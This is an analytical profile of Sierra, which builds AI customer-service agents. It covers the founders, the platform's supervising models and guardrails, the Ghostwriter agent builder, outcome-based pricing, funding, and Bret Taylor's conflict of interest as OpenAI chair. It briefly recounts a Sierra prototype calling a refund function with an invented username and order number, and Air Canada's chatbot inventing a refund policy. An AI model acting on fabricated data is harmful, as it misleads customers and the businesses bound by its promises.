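# Sierra and its founders: how Bret Taylor and Clay Bavor lead an AI agent company

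## The founders and what Sierra builds

Sierra is a San Francisco company that makes AI agents that large businesses use to deal with their customers by chat, phone and email. An AI agent is software that runs on a language model and can answer questions and take actions, such as issuing a refund. Sierra's agents are built on foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models made by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Bret Taylor and Clay Bavor founded Sierra in 2023. In Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), they say the company has hundreds of customers, including JPMorganChase, Cigna and HSBC, and is valued at $30 billion.

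### Two careers that began at Google

Taylor and Bavor started in Google's programme for associate product managers, Taylor in its first class and Bavor in its third, and they met at the company in 2005. Taylor co-created Google Maps and left in 2007. He co-founded FriendFeed, a social network that Facebook bought, and became Facebook's chief technology officer. His next company, Quip, made online productivity software. Salesforce, which sells software to businesses, paid $750 million for Quip in 2016, and Taylor eventually became co-chief executive of Salesforce with its founder, Marc Benioff.

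Robison (2024) reports in *Ex-Salesforce co-CEO Bret Taylor and longtime Googler Clay Bavor raised $110 million* that Taylor chaired Twitter's board while Elon Musk bought the company for $44 billion. In November 2023 he became chair of OpenAI's board, a post he still holds. His exit from Salesforce unsettled investors, who had expected him to succeed Benioff. Taylor and Benioff both said Taylor was going back to start-ups, but the Wall Street Journal reported growing tension between them.

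Bavor joined Google straight after his computer science degree and stayed for 18 years. In *Sierra Co-Founder Clay Bavor on Making Customer-Facing AI Agents Delightful*, a mid-2024 podcast from Sierra investor Sequoia Capital, he says he began in search and advertising, then ran the product and design teams for Gmail, Google Docs and Google Drive. He spent roughly his last ten years there on longer-term projects: virtual and augmented reality, the image-recognition tool Google Lens, and finally Google Labs, where his team was already building early applications with large language models.

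The two kept in touch through a poker group that was supposed to meet monthly but met once or twice a year. Sierra came out of a long lunch in Palo Alto, though accounts differ on the date. Bavor says they met in December 2022. According to Robison, Bavor called Taylor moments after Taylor resigned from Salesforce in January 2023. The discrepancy may be partly due to the timing of the resignation, which Contrary Research says Taylor announced in November 2022, on the day ChatGPT became public.

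They left the table with a company but no product. They shared a conviction about language models, which both had seen early. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, had shown Taylor previews of GPT-4 in 2022. Bavor had been testing PaLM, a Google model, and remembers asking it to explain the 2008 financial crisis through films. It compared the crisis to *Inception*, with debt inside debt instead of dreams inside dreams. After a few months off, the founders asked executives in various industries where such models could be useful immediately.

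Bavor justifies their choice of product by comparing it with earlier channels for reaching customers. The web gave companies a digital storefront, social networks let them talk with customers in large numbers, and smartphones put their apps in customers' pockets. He thinks software that can hold a conversation should be the next such channel. A customer who wants light running shoes could ask for them instead of guessing how a designer arranged the catalogue. Taylor gave Robison a more commercial reason, which is that technology firms have many engineers who can follow the latest research and most other companies do not.

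Taylor and Bavor founded Sierra in 2023, the year Bavor left Google in March. It launched publicly on 13 February 2024 with 30 staff, and WeightWatchers, SiriusXM, Sonos and the footwear brand OluKai were already using its agents. Reports that give 2024 as the founding year confuse the founding with the launch, which is easy to do because Sierra itself tends to count its growth from the launch.

Taylor is chief executive, while Bavor is usually described simply as co-founder. They sign the largest announcements together. Taylor presents new products in the company's demonstrations. Bavor has given the fuller account of the engineering, and the founder of Anon, a start-up that Sierra bought in November 2026, met Bavor first. This is thin evidence for a firm split between a public and a technical founder. The company has also been adding experienced managers. *Bret Taylor*, his page on Sierra's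 site, carries the announcements of Julia Brau Donnelly as chief financial officer (31 August 2026) and Kyle Randolph as chief information security officer (2 November 2026).

### A refund request, step by step

Bavor describes how an early Sierra prototype handled a customer's request to return an order for a refund. Its developers had given it a five-step returns procedure, but it skipped to the fifth step and called the return function with a username and order number it had made up. Language models in 2024 often failed to follow long instructions, and models still have no information about a retailer's orders unless they are connected to its records. Sierra's platform, Agent OS, is meant to address both problems.

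When the message comes in, the platform detects personal details such as addresses and phone numbers, and masks or encrypts them before writing anything to long-term storage. It then divides the work among several models, which Sierra calls a constellation of models. Robison reported that in early 2024 a typical agent used four or five models for each message. Sierra's *Constellation of models* reports more than 15 for the agents the company now builds, and ZenML's *Building production grade customer experience agents at enterprise scale* reports 10 to 15 per turn of conversation.

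Sierra uses so many models because a model that suits one task may do poorly at another. Models that reason well often get much worse when they have to answer quickly, as they must on a phone call. Models that write natural replies can struggle with long policy documents. For the shoe return, one fast model might look up the order while another judges whether the request looks suspicious, a third reads the returns policy and a fourth words the answer in the retailer's tone. Some of these are foundation models and some are Sierra's own. Quartz reports that Taylor describes base models from OpenAI and Anthropic with further layers that Sierra has developed. If one maker's service slows down or fails, the platform switches the task to an equivalent model elsewhere. The retailer does not choose the models or decide when to switch them.

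The agent next checks the retailer's records to find what the customer bought and when. If the purchase qualifies under the returns policy, the agent itself calls the function in the retailer's system that opens the return and starts the refund. This distinguishes it from the older customer-service chatbot, which Bavor remembers as a pile of hand-written rules with four buttons to click.

A supervising model reviews the Sierra agent's work and enforces guardrails, the rules or checks that limit what an agent may say or do. It might catch a refund that falls outside the retailer's time limit, for example. Bavor justifies the design by saying that language models are better at detecting errors in their output than at avoiding them. He may well be right, but the supervisor is also a language model and can miss errors, and in the same interview he called hallucination, the tendency of models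 to make things up, an unsolved problem. A business can be held to what its agent wrongly promises. Bavor gives the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot (not Sierra's) invented a generous refund policy for bereaved travellers. The airline refused to honour it and lost the resulting legal case.

If a customer becomes angry or especially frustrated, the agent transfers them to a person. Sierra also uses AI to flag problematic conversations for staff to review afterwards. Bavor claimed in 2024 that one customer's agent resolved more than 70 percent of incoming inquiries, and that people rated Sierra's agents at about 4.5 out of 5, in some cases higher than human staff. He acknowledged that human staff often get the hardest cases, so the two ratings are not directly comparable.

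### Ghostwriter, and what it leaves to people

At first Sierra built the agents for its customers. Bavor told Robison that most businesses would rather buy a couch than buy lumber and cushions and make one. Developers, most of whom worked at Sierra, wrote each agent's goals and guardrails in a programming language that Sierra had designed for the purpose.

Ghostwriter, an AI agent that builds other agents, moves much of that work to the customer. My AskAI's *Sierra AI* (2026), a guide from a competing vendor, dates it to March 2026. The customer's staff describe what they want in plain English, or upload written procedures, support call transcripts, recordings or photographs of a whiteboard. According to Sierra's *Agents as a Service*, Ghostwriter works out the main behaviours and exceptions, then produces an agent for voice, chat and email in more than 30 languages. It tests changes in a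 sandbox, a copy of the system cut off from real customers. A companion tool, Explorer, searches past conversations for trends and weak spots, which Ghostwriter can try to fix. Since September 2026, Ghostwriter has also worked inside the messaging programs Slack and Teams, where it can propose changes without being asked.

Sierra calls the agent's instructions Journeys. ZenML says they take the place of source code but are written in ordinary language. This matters for oversight because a manager who cannot program can still read what the agent is supposed to do.

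The staff still decide what the agent is for. They set its policies, guardrails and tone, and choose which tools and knowledge it can use. In its report on a customer event, Sierra said that building has become easy and that the scarce skill is now finding the right customer problem and exercising good judgment. How much the staff check before a change goes live is less clear. *Agents as a Service* says Ghostwriter prepares its improvements for review, but also describes an automatic cycle of analysis, testing and shipping. The founders' November 2026 post says Ghostwriter deploys agents as well as building them. ZenML mentions a release stage with change management and governance procedures, so large customers can evidently choose to require approval.

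Mary Orrell, a vice president of customer operations at one of Sierra's customers, says in Sierra's *How customer teams became software builders* that her team can now build, test and launch improvements in real time, where the same work once took days or weeks of coordination among several teams. Some of that coordination was presumably just delay, but some of it may have let other people review the changes.

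### Loans, claims and the customer's own agent

Bavor said in 2024 that returns and faulty radios were among the simpler things people might want an agent to handle. Sierra has since moved toward transactions with more at stake. By May 2026 it was claiming billions of customer interactions, including home refinancing and insurance claims. Sierra's *Takeaways from our Ghostwriter Hackathon* describes a hackathon the company ran for 30 people from 17 businesses. One team built an agent that takes in property claims and photographs of the damage, and another built one that verifies a borrower's finances and assesses eligibility for a loan. These were exercises, and an agent that works at the end of a workshop is still far from one a bank would use with applicants.

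Sierra's contract with the US insurer Guardian Life illustrates what its agents do. Dina (2026), in *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents*, reports that the agents will take about a million calls a year to verify dental benefits, and will also handle payments and questions about the status of claims. Reporting a claim's status is much less sensitive than deciding the claim. Guardian's chief strategy officer said the agents would free staff for cases that need human judgment, but the insurer published no targets against which to measure the result.

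In July 2026, Sierra introduced Horizon, a product for agents that pursue a goal over days or weeks, such as originating a loan or getting an insurer's prior authorisation for a medical procedure. These jobs involve many systems, some of which have no API through which other programs can use them directly, so Sierra bought the start-up Anon. In *Sierra acquires Anon*, the 5 November announcement, Anon's founder Mason (2026) explains that its software lets agents use websites as people do, by signing in, passing multi-factor authentication, moving through pages and filling in forms. Mason calls reliability the hardest problem in this kind of work and claims that Anon has completed hundreds of thousands of complex tasks for customers.

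Consumers have also begun to send their own agents to companies. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a personal agent that has its own browser and works across its user's apps. When such an agent reaches a company's website, the company can block it, or the agent can sign in as its user and do anything the user could. Sierra and Meta are leading work on an open standard, the Personal Agent Protocol or "Poppy", to give companies options between these two. A hotel, for example, could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the guest signs in, and require the guest's approval for a booking.

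A company publishes a small file at a fixed address on its website that lists what agents may ask for and how to connect. A visiting agent reads the file and can check stock or a returns policy as a guest, without signing in. If the task needs an account, the customer signs in, typically on the company's own page, and decides what to allow. According to poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), the October draft let the customer choose between read-only and write access. The sample file for version 1.0 has separate permissions for seeing orders, changing them and editing saved addresses. The company decides whether the visiting agent then works through its web pages, its APIs or an agent of its own, which is what Sierra sells.

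Sierra announced the standard on 6 October 2026, published a draft three days later and released version 1.0 on 13 November, by which time it counted more than 100 partners. Sierra said that Muse would look for the file on every site it visits and that every shop on Shopify, the e-commerce platform, would publish one automatically. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) found that on 17 November three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury were still publishing version 0.4 files, which an agent built only for 1.0 cannot use. Companies are also at different stages of using the standard. Mercury's customers can have an agent review transactions and request transfers, subject to the account's approval rules. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and bookings, but buying a ticket without leaving the conversation is still in development, and the lender Synchrony is only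 exploring what it might offer.

Poppy is not alone, either. Dina (2026) points out in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* that Stripe and Shopify, both partners from the start, had already joined a protocol run by Visa. Decagon launched PACT, its own answer to the consent problem, on the same day as Sierra. In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, Neely (2026) welcomes an open standard but doubts that openness settles who benefits. He argues that most customers will accept whatever permissions the system recommends, so whoever sets the defaults in effect sets the rules. He also objects that a protocol can specify which agents may enter without establishing who is responsible for their mistakes. Version 1.0 leaves signed approvals, and payments tied to them, for later.

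## Funding, revenue and control

Sierra announced five funding rounds between February 2024 and November 2026, totaling about $3.3 billion. It reports its income as annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription or repeat income expressed as a yearly rate. A company that took in $10 million in recurring income last month has an ARR of $120 million, even if it is a few months old and losing money. For each round, the table shows the latest ARR Sierra had announced when the round became public.

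| Announced | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation | Latest announced ARR | Valuation ÷ ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $110 million | Sequoia, Benchmark | about $1 billion | – | – |
| October 2024 | $175 million | Greenoaks | $4.5 billion | – | – |
| September 2025 | $350 million | Greenoaks | $10 billion | – | – |
| May 2026 | $950 million | Tiger Global, GV | $15.8 billion | $150 million (February 2026) | about 105 |
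| November 2026 | $1.75 billion | Greenoaks, Lightspeed | $30 billion | over $400 million (October 2026) | about 75 |

Sierra had little revenue when its early investors backed it. Robison reported the $110 million in funding when Sierra launched, and The Information later put the valuation in that round at $1 billion. Within the year, Greenoaks was ready to invest at more than four times that valuation. The Information's reporters took that deal as a sign of how highly investors valued young AI companies with little revenue, especially those run by Silicon Valley veterans. Sacra, which estimates private companies' finances, puts Sierra's annual recurring revenue at $26 million at the end of 2024, so the Greenoaks deal valued Sierra at about 173 times that estimate.

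In May 2026 Sierra gave its valuation only as "over $15 billion". Outside reports give a more exact figure of $15.8 billion, which the company directory Komo describes as post-money, meaning it includes the newly invested cash. Sierra also said in May that it had more than $1 billion to invest. The four funding rounds up to then total $1.585 billion, so if the $1 billion was cash in hand, Sierra had spent less than $600 million more than its customers had paid it. This is a loose upper limit, but Sierra has published little else about its losses.

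It is unclear whether the November round has closed. Taylor and Bavor wrote "We're raising $1.75 billion", while International Business Times' *Salesforce Ex-CEO's AI Startup Sierra Hits $30 Billion Valuation* (2026) describes the money as already raised. The founders' wording alone proves little, because they also wrote "We're raising" in May about a $950 million round that Sierra's law firm, Fenwick, lists among its completed work. Their November post gives no closing date and doesn't specify whether the $30 billion includes the new money. The new investors get 5.8 percent of the company if it does and 5.5 percent if it doesn't.

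### What 75 times ARR means

Going by the announced figures, Sierra's valuation fell from about 105 times ARR in May to 75 times in November. Much of that fall is probably due to an outdated ARR figure. The $150 million figure was already three months old in May, and Sacra estimates that ARR had reached $200 million by then, which would make the May ratio 79. If so, investors paid nearly the same for each dollar of ARR in both rounds, and growth in ARR explains why the valuation almost doubled.

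At a valuation of 75 times ARR, investors are betting on growth. If ARR doubled every year for three years, it would reach $3.2 billion, and today's $30 billion valuation would be a little over nine times that. Sacra's estimates show faster recent growth, with ARR rising from $100 million to $200 million in six months and doubling again in five.

The ratio does not show profit or how many customers will stay. In *Living on a Razors Edge*, an issue of his newsletter on software companies, Ball (2026) complains that founders love to show how fast they reached $100 million in ARR, while hardly anyone talks about keeping it. He argues that keeping it takes account managers, and so a lot more staff. ARR is also less reliable for Sierra than for a company that sells yearly subscriptions, because much of Sierra's income depends on how many cases its agents resolve, and a retailer's agent will resolve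 more in December than in February. The announcements of the $100 million mark and the November round do not explain how Sierra turns such income into a yearly rate.

All the announced ARR and customer figures come from Sierra, which as a private company does not have to publish audited accounts. Sierra said in May that it served over 40 percent of the Fortune 50, the fifty largest US companies by revenue. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*, relays a later figure of almost half. Over 40 percent means at least 21 companies, but a company running one small agent may count the same as one that sends Sierra most of its calls.

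In November 2025, Sierra (2025) wrote that its customers serve more than 95 percent of Black Friday shoppers in the United States. By early 2026, it was writing that agents built on its platform "touch" over 95 percent of US shoppers. These claims differ because a person can shop at a store that uses Sierra without dealing with its agent.

### Charging by result

Most business software companies charge per seat, a fee for each employee who uses the software, and cloud computing companies charge by use. Sierra mainly uses outcome-based pricing, in which the customer pays when the agent achieves an agreed result. Taylor explains the typical arrangement to Ravi Gupta, then a partner at Sequoia Capital, in the firm's *How AI is Reinventing Software Business Models*. Sierra and the customer negotiate a rate in advance. The customer pays it each time the agent resolves an issue alone, and pays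 nothing if the agent has to bring in a person. Taylor compares this to a salesperson's commission.

An outcome can be a resolved conversation, an averted cancellation or an extra sale. In November 2026 the founders added loans originated, drivers onboarded and insurance claims paid. According to Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents*, the company agrees criteria for each outcome with the customer beforehand, and it distinguishes a quick answer from a problem that would take technical support staff 20 minutes. The post says handovers are free "in most cases", a slightly weaker claim than Taylor's. Sierra may charge per conversation, regardless of the outcome, for agents that only greet and route callers.

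Sierra negotiates its rates privately, but Sacra's *Sierra's per-resolution model disrupts help desks* estimates them at $1.50 per resolution. At that rate, a retailer whose agent resolves 7,000 of 10,000 phone calls in a month would owe Sierra $10,500. The retailer would pay Sierra nothing for the 3,000 calls the agent passes to its staff, though it would still have to pay the staff.

Sierra pays for the models on all 10,000 calls. If they cost 20 cents a call, Sierra spends $2,000 on models and has $8,500 left for wages and everything else. If a faulty update cuts the resolved calls to 5,000, the model bill stays at $2,000 and Sierra has $5,500 left, 35 percent less. The retailer's bill falls to $7,500, but its staff have 2,000 more calls to answer.

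The 20 cents is an assumption, but it is consistent with Taylor's claim, reported by Contrary Research, that contact centres cost $10 to $20 per call and that language models can cut this "by two orders of magnitude", or to between 10 and 20 cents. At $1.50, the retailer would pay roughly a tenth of the price of a call handled by a human. Sierra has to cover its other expenses from the difference between $1.50 and the cost of the models.

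### Whose interests it aligns

Sierra argues, with good reason, that this pricing aligns its interests with its customers'. A vendor that charges per seat loses income when its AI lets a customer employ fewer support staff, and one that charges by use earns more when its software is wasteful. In *Outcomemaxxing* (2026), Sierra says that when it fails to deliver, its margins suffer and customers leave. It also bears the risk of choosing the wrong model, and gains if a cheaper one can do the same work.

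Under outcome-based pricing, it can be unclear which conversations should count as successful. A caller who hangs up after the agent explains the returns policy may have got her answer or may have given up. My AskAI's *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?* shows that vendors use different criteria. Fin, a competing support agent, can charge for some conversations that end with a handover to a person, if the customer set up the procedure that way. Decagon, another competitor, charges when a conversation has been deliberately tagged "AI resolved". Sierra's criteria are agreed beforehand, but neither of its two posts on pricing explains who counts the outcomes or how a customer can contest a charge.

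Charging for outcomes gets harder as the outcomes become more valuable. Sierra acknowledges that the model works only where the agent acts largely by itself and clearly causes the result. Otherwise, it says, the parties face "an endless debate". The consultancy Bain & Company thinks customer support meets these conditions but that other areas meet them less clearly. Yet Sierra is expanding into sales, retention and lending. A subscriber who calls to cancel and accepts a discount might have stayed anyway, and a mortgage usually needs work from several people before it closes. Sierra admits that it meets a new problem or edge case every quarter, and it still charges by consumption for some work. The founders' statement in November that they charge for outcomes, "not usage or tokens", therefore oversimplifies the company's pricing.

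Outcome pricing also rewards easy cases. If a password reset and a tangled billing dispute earn the same fee, Sierra gains more by improving the agent at password resets. Charging more for harder cases helps, provided Sierra and the business can agree on which cases are hard. Sierra also has a financial reason to keep callers talking to the agent, because it usually earns nothing when the agent hands them over to a person. The business may want the same thing, since its staff are expensive. The pricing aligns Sierra's interests with those of the business, but the caller is not a party to the contract and may want to talk to a person. A business can catch this problem by tracking complaints and repeat calls, and it can switch to another provider, which limits the effect of Sierra's incentive.

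Sierra has not published its margins, so outsiders cannot tell how profitable the arrangement is. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup Sierra valued at $15B in new $950M funding round* (2026) suggests that the company may use its funding to replace some of the proprietary models it relies on with its own, as other AI start-ups have done to reduce running costs. Sierra expects computing costs to fall while a resolved claim or a retained subscriber keeps its value. But competitors' costs will fall too, so the price Sierra can charge may drop even if the value holds.

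### Who owns Sierra

Forbes estimated in November 2025 that Taylor owned roughly 25 percent of Sierra, then worth $10 billion. Quartz gives an estimate of $2.5 billion for each founder's fortune, which suggests that Bavor's stake is similar. If each held 25 percent then and has sold nothing, the two later rounds would have reduced each stake to about 22 percent, worth about $6.6 billion at the November valuation. Together they would hold a little under half of the company. These calculations rely on Forbes's estimate and ignore any new shares that Sierra has issued to employees.

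Outside investors have probably bought a smaller share of Sierra than one would expect from the amounts raised. If every valuation in the table is post-money, the stakes sold in the five rounds add up to about 27 percent of the company, because each round sold a small stake at a high price. Greenoaks led three of the rounds. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent startup Sierra raises $350M in funding at $10B valuation* (2025) reported that it was leading for the second time, and the founders say that all their earlier lead investors are investing more in the November round.

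Sierra has not disclosed whether Taylor and Bavor hold stock with extra votes, which lets many founders keep control after they have sold most of their company. It also has not disclosed whether either founder can outvote the other, or what rights its investors have to block a sale or replace the chief executive.

Sierra has not published a full list of directors. The Org's *Peter Fenton* lists Fenton, a general partner at Benchmark, as a board member since 2023, and Komo reports that Gupta took a seat for Sequoia. Both men represented firms that led the first round, and both directory entries could be out of date. No public document shows whether the board has any director independent of the founders and investors. This matters more than usual because Sierra's chief executive also chairs the board of one of its suppliers.

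### Salesforce and the other rivals

The Information describes the rivalry between Taylor and Benioff, his former co-chief executive, as one of the most intense and personal in Silicon Valley. After leaving Salesforce, Taylor discussed ideas for a new company with Fenton, knowing that Benioff would be a formidable opponent if they competed. He then founded Sierra, whose agents manage customer relationships. Businesses use much of Salesforce's software for the same purpose. A consultant who works with Salesforce customers told The Information that Sierra had courted those customers and signed some, including SiriusXM and Sonos. Neither Taylor nor Benioff would comment.

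Salesforce sells its own agents under the name Agentforce, and in June 2026 it agreed to buy Fin for $3.6 billion. That is less than an eighth of Sierra's November valuation, though the comparison means little without Fin's revenue. Salesforce also has an advantage that Sierra cannot easily buy with its funding, because many businesses keep their customer records in Salesforce, and Sierra's agents need to read and update those records.

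In *Sierra vs Decagon*, Asplund compares Sierra with an outsourced call centre turned into a software product. Decagon sells agents for the same work and also charges by outcome, though Bain says it offers customers another way to pay. Zendesk has long sold help-desk software by the seat, but Stanciuc says it is moving toward charging by outcome too. Taylor told Gupta that an established company finds it harder to change its business model than to catch up on technology, partly because shareholders are impatient with the change. If Zendesk succeeds in changing its model, Sierra will lose part of its advantage over established companies.

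Fenton told CNBC that Sierra was "by all measures the winner" in its category, but he is an investor in the company. Nicastro (2026), in *Sierra Raises $950M at $15B Valuation, Eyes Transformation Beyond Customer Support*, considers it an open question whether Sierra can stay ahead as Salesforce, Microsoft and the makers of contact-centre software expand their own agents. Competition may also affect Sierra's prices. Sacra puts Fin's price at $0.99 per resolution, against an estimated $1.50 for Sierra, which gives a business that could use either for the same calls a reason to ask Sierra for a discount.

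## Taylor's two jobs: chairing OpenAI and running Sierra

OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, before Sierra launched. Microsoft, Tiger Global and other OpenAI investors wanted Altman back and the directors replaced, and Fortune (2023) reported that Taylor was among the candidates being considered. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, whose company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, led the talks between the factions, according to a second Fortune report (2023). Altman returned within days, and Taylor became chair as part of the settlement.

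Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was therefore involved in the negotiation that produced OpenAI's chair, though the extent of its role is disputed. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) quotes a lawyer for Elon Musk who called Nadella "instrumental" in choosing the new board. Nadella denied demanding Altman's return and said Microsoft was trying to steady the company. Taylor said in an interview that he accepted because he was anxious that weekend that OpenAI's mission was at risk (Robison, 2024, *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he'll recuse himself*).

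That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people or better, benefits all of humanity. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has been responsible for protecting it. The Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC. The business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and its investors expect a return. Taylor chairs both the Foundation's board and the board it oversees, while also running Sierra.

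### Where the two companies meet

Sierra buys OpenAI's models, so the two companies have opposing interests on price, as any customer and supplier do. Sierra also uses models from other companies, which limits what OpenAI can charge it.

Sierra is also a partner in Frontier, the platform OpenAI launched in February 2026 for large organisations to build, run and manage AI agents. *OpenAI unveils Frontier to deploy AI coworkers at scale* (Tarre, 2026) lists Sierra among six companies that will work with OpenAI on deployments. The partnership could be worth a lot to Sierra, since Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, said Frontier could become a way for software companies to get into large businesses (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises*). But Decagon, one of Sierra's closest competitors, is on the same list, so the partnership isn't evidence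 that OpenAI favours its chair's company.

OpenAI's Frontier overlaps with what Sierra sells. Frontier connects agents to customer records and ticketing systems, lets them act in those systems within set permissions, and includes tools to test and improve the agents. OpenAI also sends its own engineers to help customers get agents working. A business could use all this to build a customer-service agent without Sierra. Early adopters include State Farm and Uber, large consumer businesses of the kind Sierra courts.

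The two companies have had at least one investor in common, Tiger Global. It was an OpenAI shareholder in 2023, when it backed Altman's return, and a lead investor in Sierra's May 2026 round. If it still holds both stakes, it has less reason than OpenAI's other shareholders to object to a deal that favours Sierra. This tie is weaker than the other two because Taylor does not control what Tiger Global buys.

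Other OpenAI directors also have business ties to the company. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the custody bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. Both banks are OpenAI customers profiled on its website, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of the restructuring by lawyers and advocates at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. Because Vélez and Vince run OpenAI customers themselves, they may be slow to press Taylor about running Sierra, which is also a customer.

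### Taylor's defence, and what OpenAI has sold since

When Sierra launched in February 2024, Taylor told Robison that his role at OpenAI was governance and that he did not run the company day to day. That is a fair description of a chair's work, and it removes some concerns, since a chair does not normally decide what OpenAI charges for a model or which customer gets help first. But a board hires and fires the chief executive, approves the largest deals and reviews strategy, and those decisions shape which markets OpenAI enters. The Decoder's *Some OpenAI shareholders reportedly question whether Altman can steer the company* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Taylor's name had come up as a possible replacement for Altman. Taylor publicly backed Altman, but a chair who is discussed as a possible chief executive is still close to the business.

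Taylor also argued that Sierra worked "at a slightly higher altitude" than OpenAI and did not compete with it directly, because OpenAI was trying to build AGI while Sierra made a product for businesses. This was mostly right at the time. OpenAI already sold ChatGPT Enterprise, but Goldman says it was originally pitched as a way to help employees do their work. The agents in OpenAI's Frontier log into applications and do the work themselves. She calls Frontier OpenAI's most aggressive move into the corporate world yet and asks whether it could displace the agent platforms of companies such as Salesforce. Her article does not mention Sierra, but the same question applies to it.

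Simo answered in February 2026 that OpenAI would not build everything itself and that businesses would need many partners. She may have meant it, but OpenAI could change its plans by 2027. Sierra has meanwhile moved closer to OpenAI's business with Ghostwriter, which builds agents, and Horizon, which handles tasks that last weeks, so Taylor's claim about altitude has held up worse than anything else he said in 2024.

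Reid Hoffman, who had shown Taylor early versions of GPT-4, faced a similar problem and left OpenAI's board in 2023 to avoid the perception of a conflict with other AI start-ups he was involved with. Musk gave a comparable reason, at least in public, when he left the board in 2018. Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that Musk told staff he was leaving because Tesla would be recruiting the same AI engineers.

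Taylor's position is harder to defend than Hoffman's because he runs the other company, Sierra, and chairs OpenAI's board, where Hoffman had one seat. In his favour, he was already well into building Sierra when he joined the board, during a crisis in which OpenAI needed directors both sides could accept. That is a good argument for taking the job in November 2023, but a weaker one for keeping it after Frontier.

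### What recusal can and cannot do

Taylor's remaining argument was that he could recuse himself "whenever there is a potential for overlap". Suppose OpenAI's managers ask the board to approve a finished customer-service agent, to be sold to retailers and banks for a fee per resolved case. Taylor would declare his interest, receive none of the papers and leave the meeting while another director chaired the debate and vote. Done properly, recusal prevents the most obvious abuse, a chair blocking a good product because it would hurt his own company.

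It does much less to limit what Taylor knows. A product like this would appear in budgets, hiring plans and revenue forecasts long before any vote, and a chair normally sees all of them. Even if he acted honestly, he could not forget what he had read when he next planned Sierra's products. OpenAI could withhold those documents from him, but he would have to miss more of the board's work as OpenAI's income came to depend more on business agents. The remaining directors would also know that the new product would compete with their chair's company.

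Recusal doesn't help with decisions that never reach the board. If OpenAI's managers raised the price of a model that Sierra uses, the board probably wouldn't vote on it. In the example of the retailer with 10,000 calls a month, a rise in model costs from 20 to 40 cents a call would cut what Sierra has left from $8,500 to $6,500. Managers might spare the chair's company such a rise without Taylor asking. A rule that Sierra gets the same terms as Decagon, checked by someone outside management, would help more here than recusal.

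Taylor's promise also has no stated limits. Read literally, "potential for overlap" now covers much of OpenAI's enterprise business. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation published specific recusal terms when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also advises the US government, joined its board in September 2026. In his government post, he will stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models. Those terms are clear, though they restrict his government work, not his work for OpenAI.

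Public accounts do not make clear whether Taylor has ever recused himself from an OpenAI decision. Boards seldom publish their minutes, so the lack of reports is weak evidence either way. His financial interest in OpenAI, if any, is also unclear. A large stake would offset part of his loss if OpenAI took Sierra's customers. If he has no stake, he has a financial interest in only one of the two companies, Sierra.

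A stock market listing would probably make some of this public, because US securities rules require public companies to disclose significant dealings with their directors' businesses. OpenAI is considering a listing as soon as 2027. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, said in a commentary for Fortune (2026) that it had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to ensure that OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks.

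### The agreements with the attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring. In a May 2025 letter to the California attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would stay in control and become a significant shareholder in the new business. The two offices allowed the restructuring that October in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

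The concessions require a majority of the business's directors to be independent. OpenAI must also have a conflict of interest policy and staff its audit, pay and nominating committees entirely with independent directors. Directors who sit on both boards must attend yearly training on their duties to each. But the board itself decides whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. If the test for independence rules out only employees and managers, every director except Altman passes. Not For Private Gain argues that most directors have ties to OpenAI's business, or investments in the sector, that could affect their judgment when the mission and profit conflict.

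As of September 2026, OpenAI had not published the details of its conflict policy or confirmed who sat on the three committees, according to the same review. The reviewers asked OpenAI to state which directors it counts as independent and by what standard. Taylor's status is unclear because he is not an OpenAI employee but runs a company that is both a customer and a partner of OpenAI.

The agreements' strictest rules concern safety. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board, can require safeguards or halt a model's release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the business's board but may observe its meetings. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and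 had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee uses its power, although he did not say which models it held up or why.

The safety rules, however, barely apply to Taylor's conflict of interest. Sierra might want a new model released sooner, but it has far more to gain or lose from OpenAI's prices, partnerships and choice of markets. Those are ordinary commercial decisions covered by the conflict policy, which is not public.

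### What the critics allege

The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) announced a report that the group had compiled with the Midas Project, another watchdog, from more than 200 sources. One of the report's charges is that directors with "significant potential conflicts of interest" were overseeing the decision to restructure. A potential conflict is an interest that could sway a decision, whether or not it does. In the announcement, the Tech Oversight Project's executive director, Sacha Haworth, accuses Altman of self-dealing, but Taylor is not mentioned.

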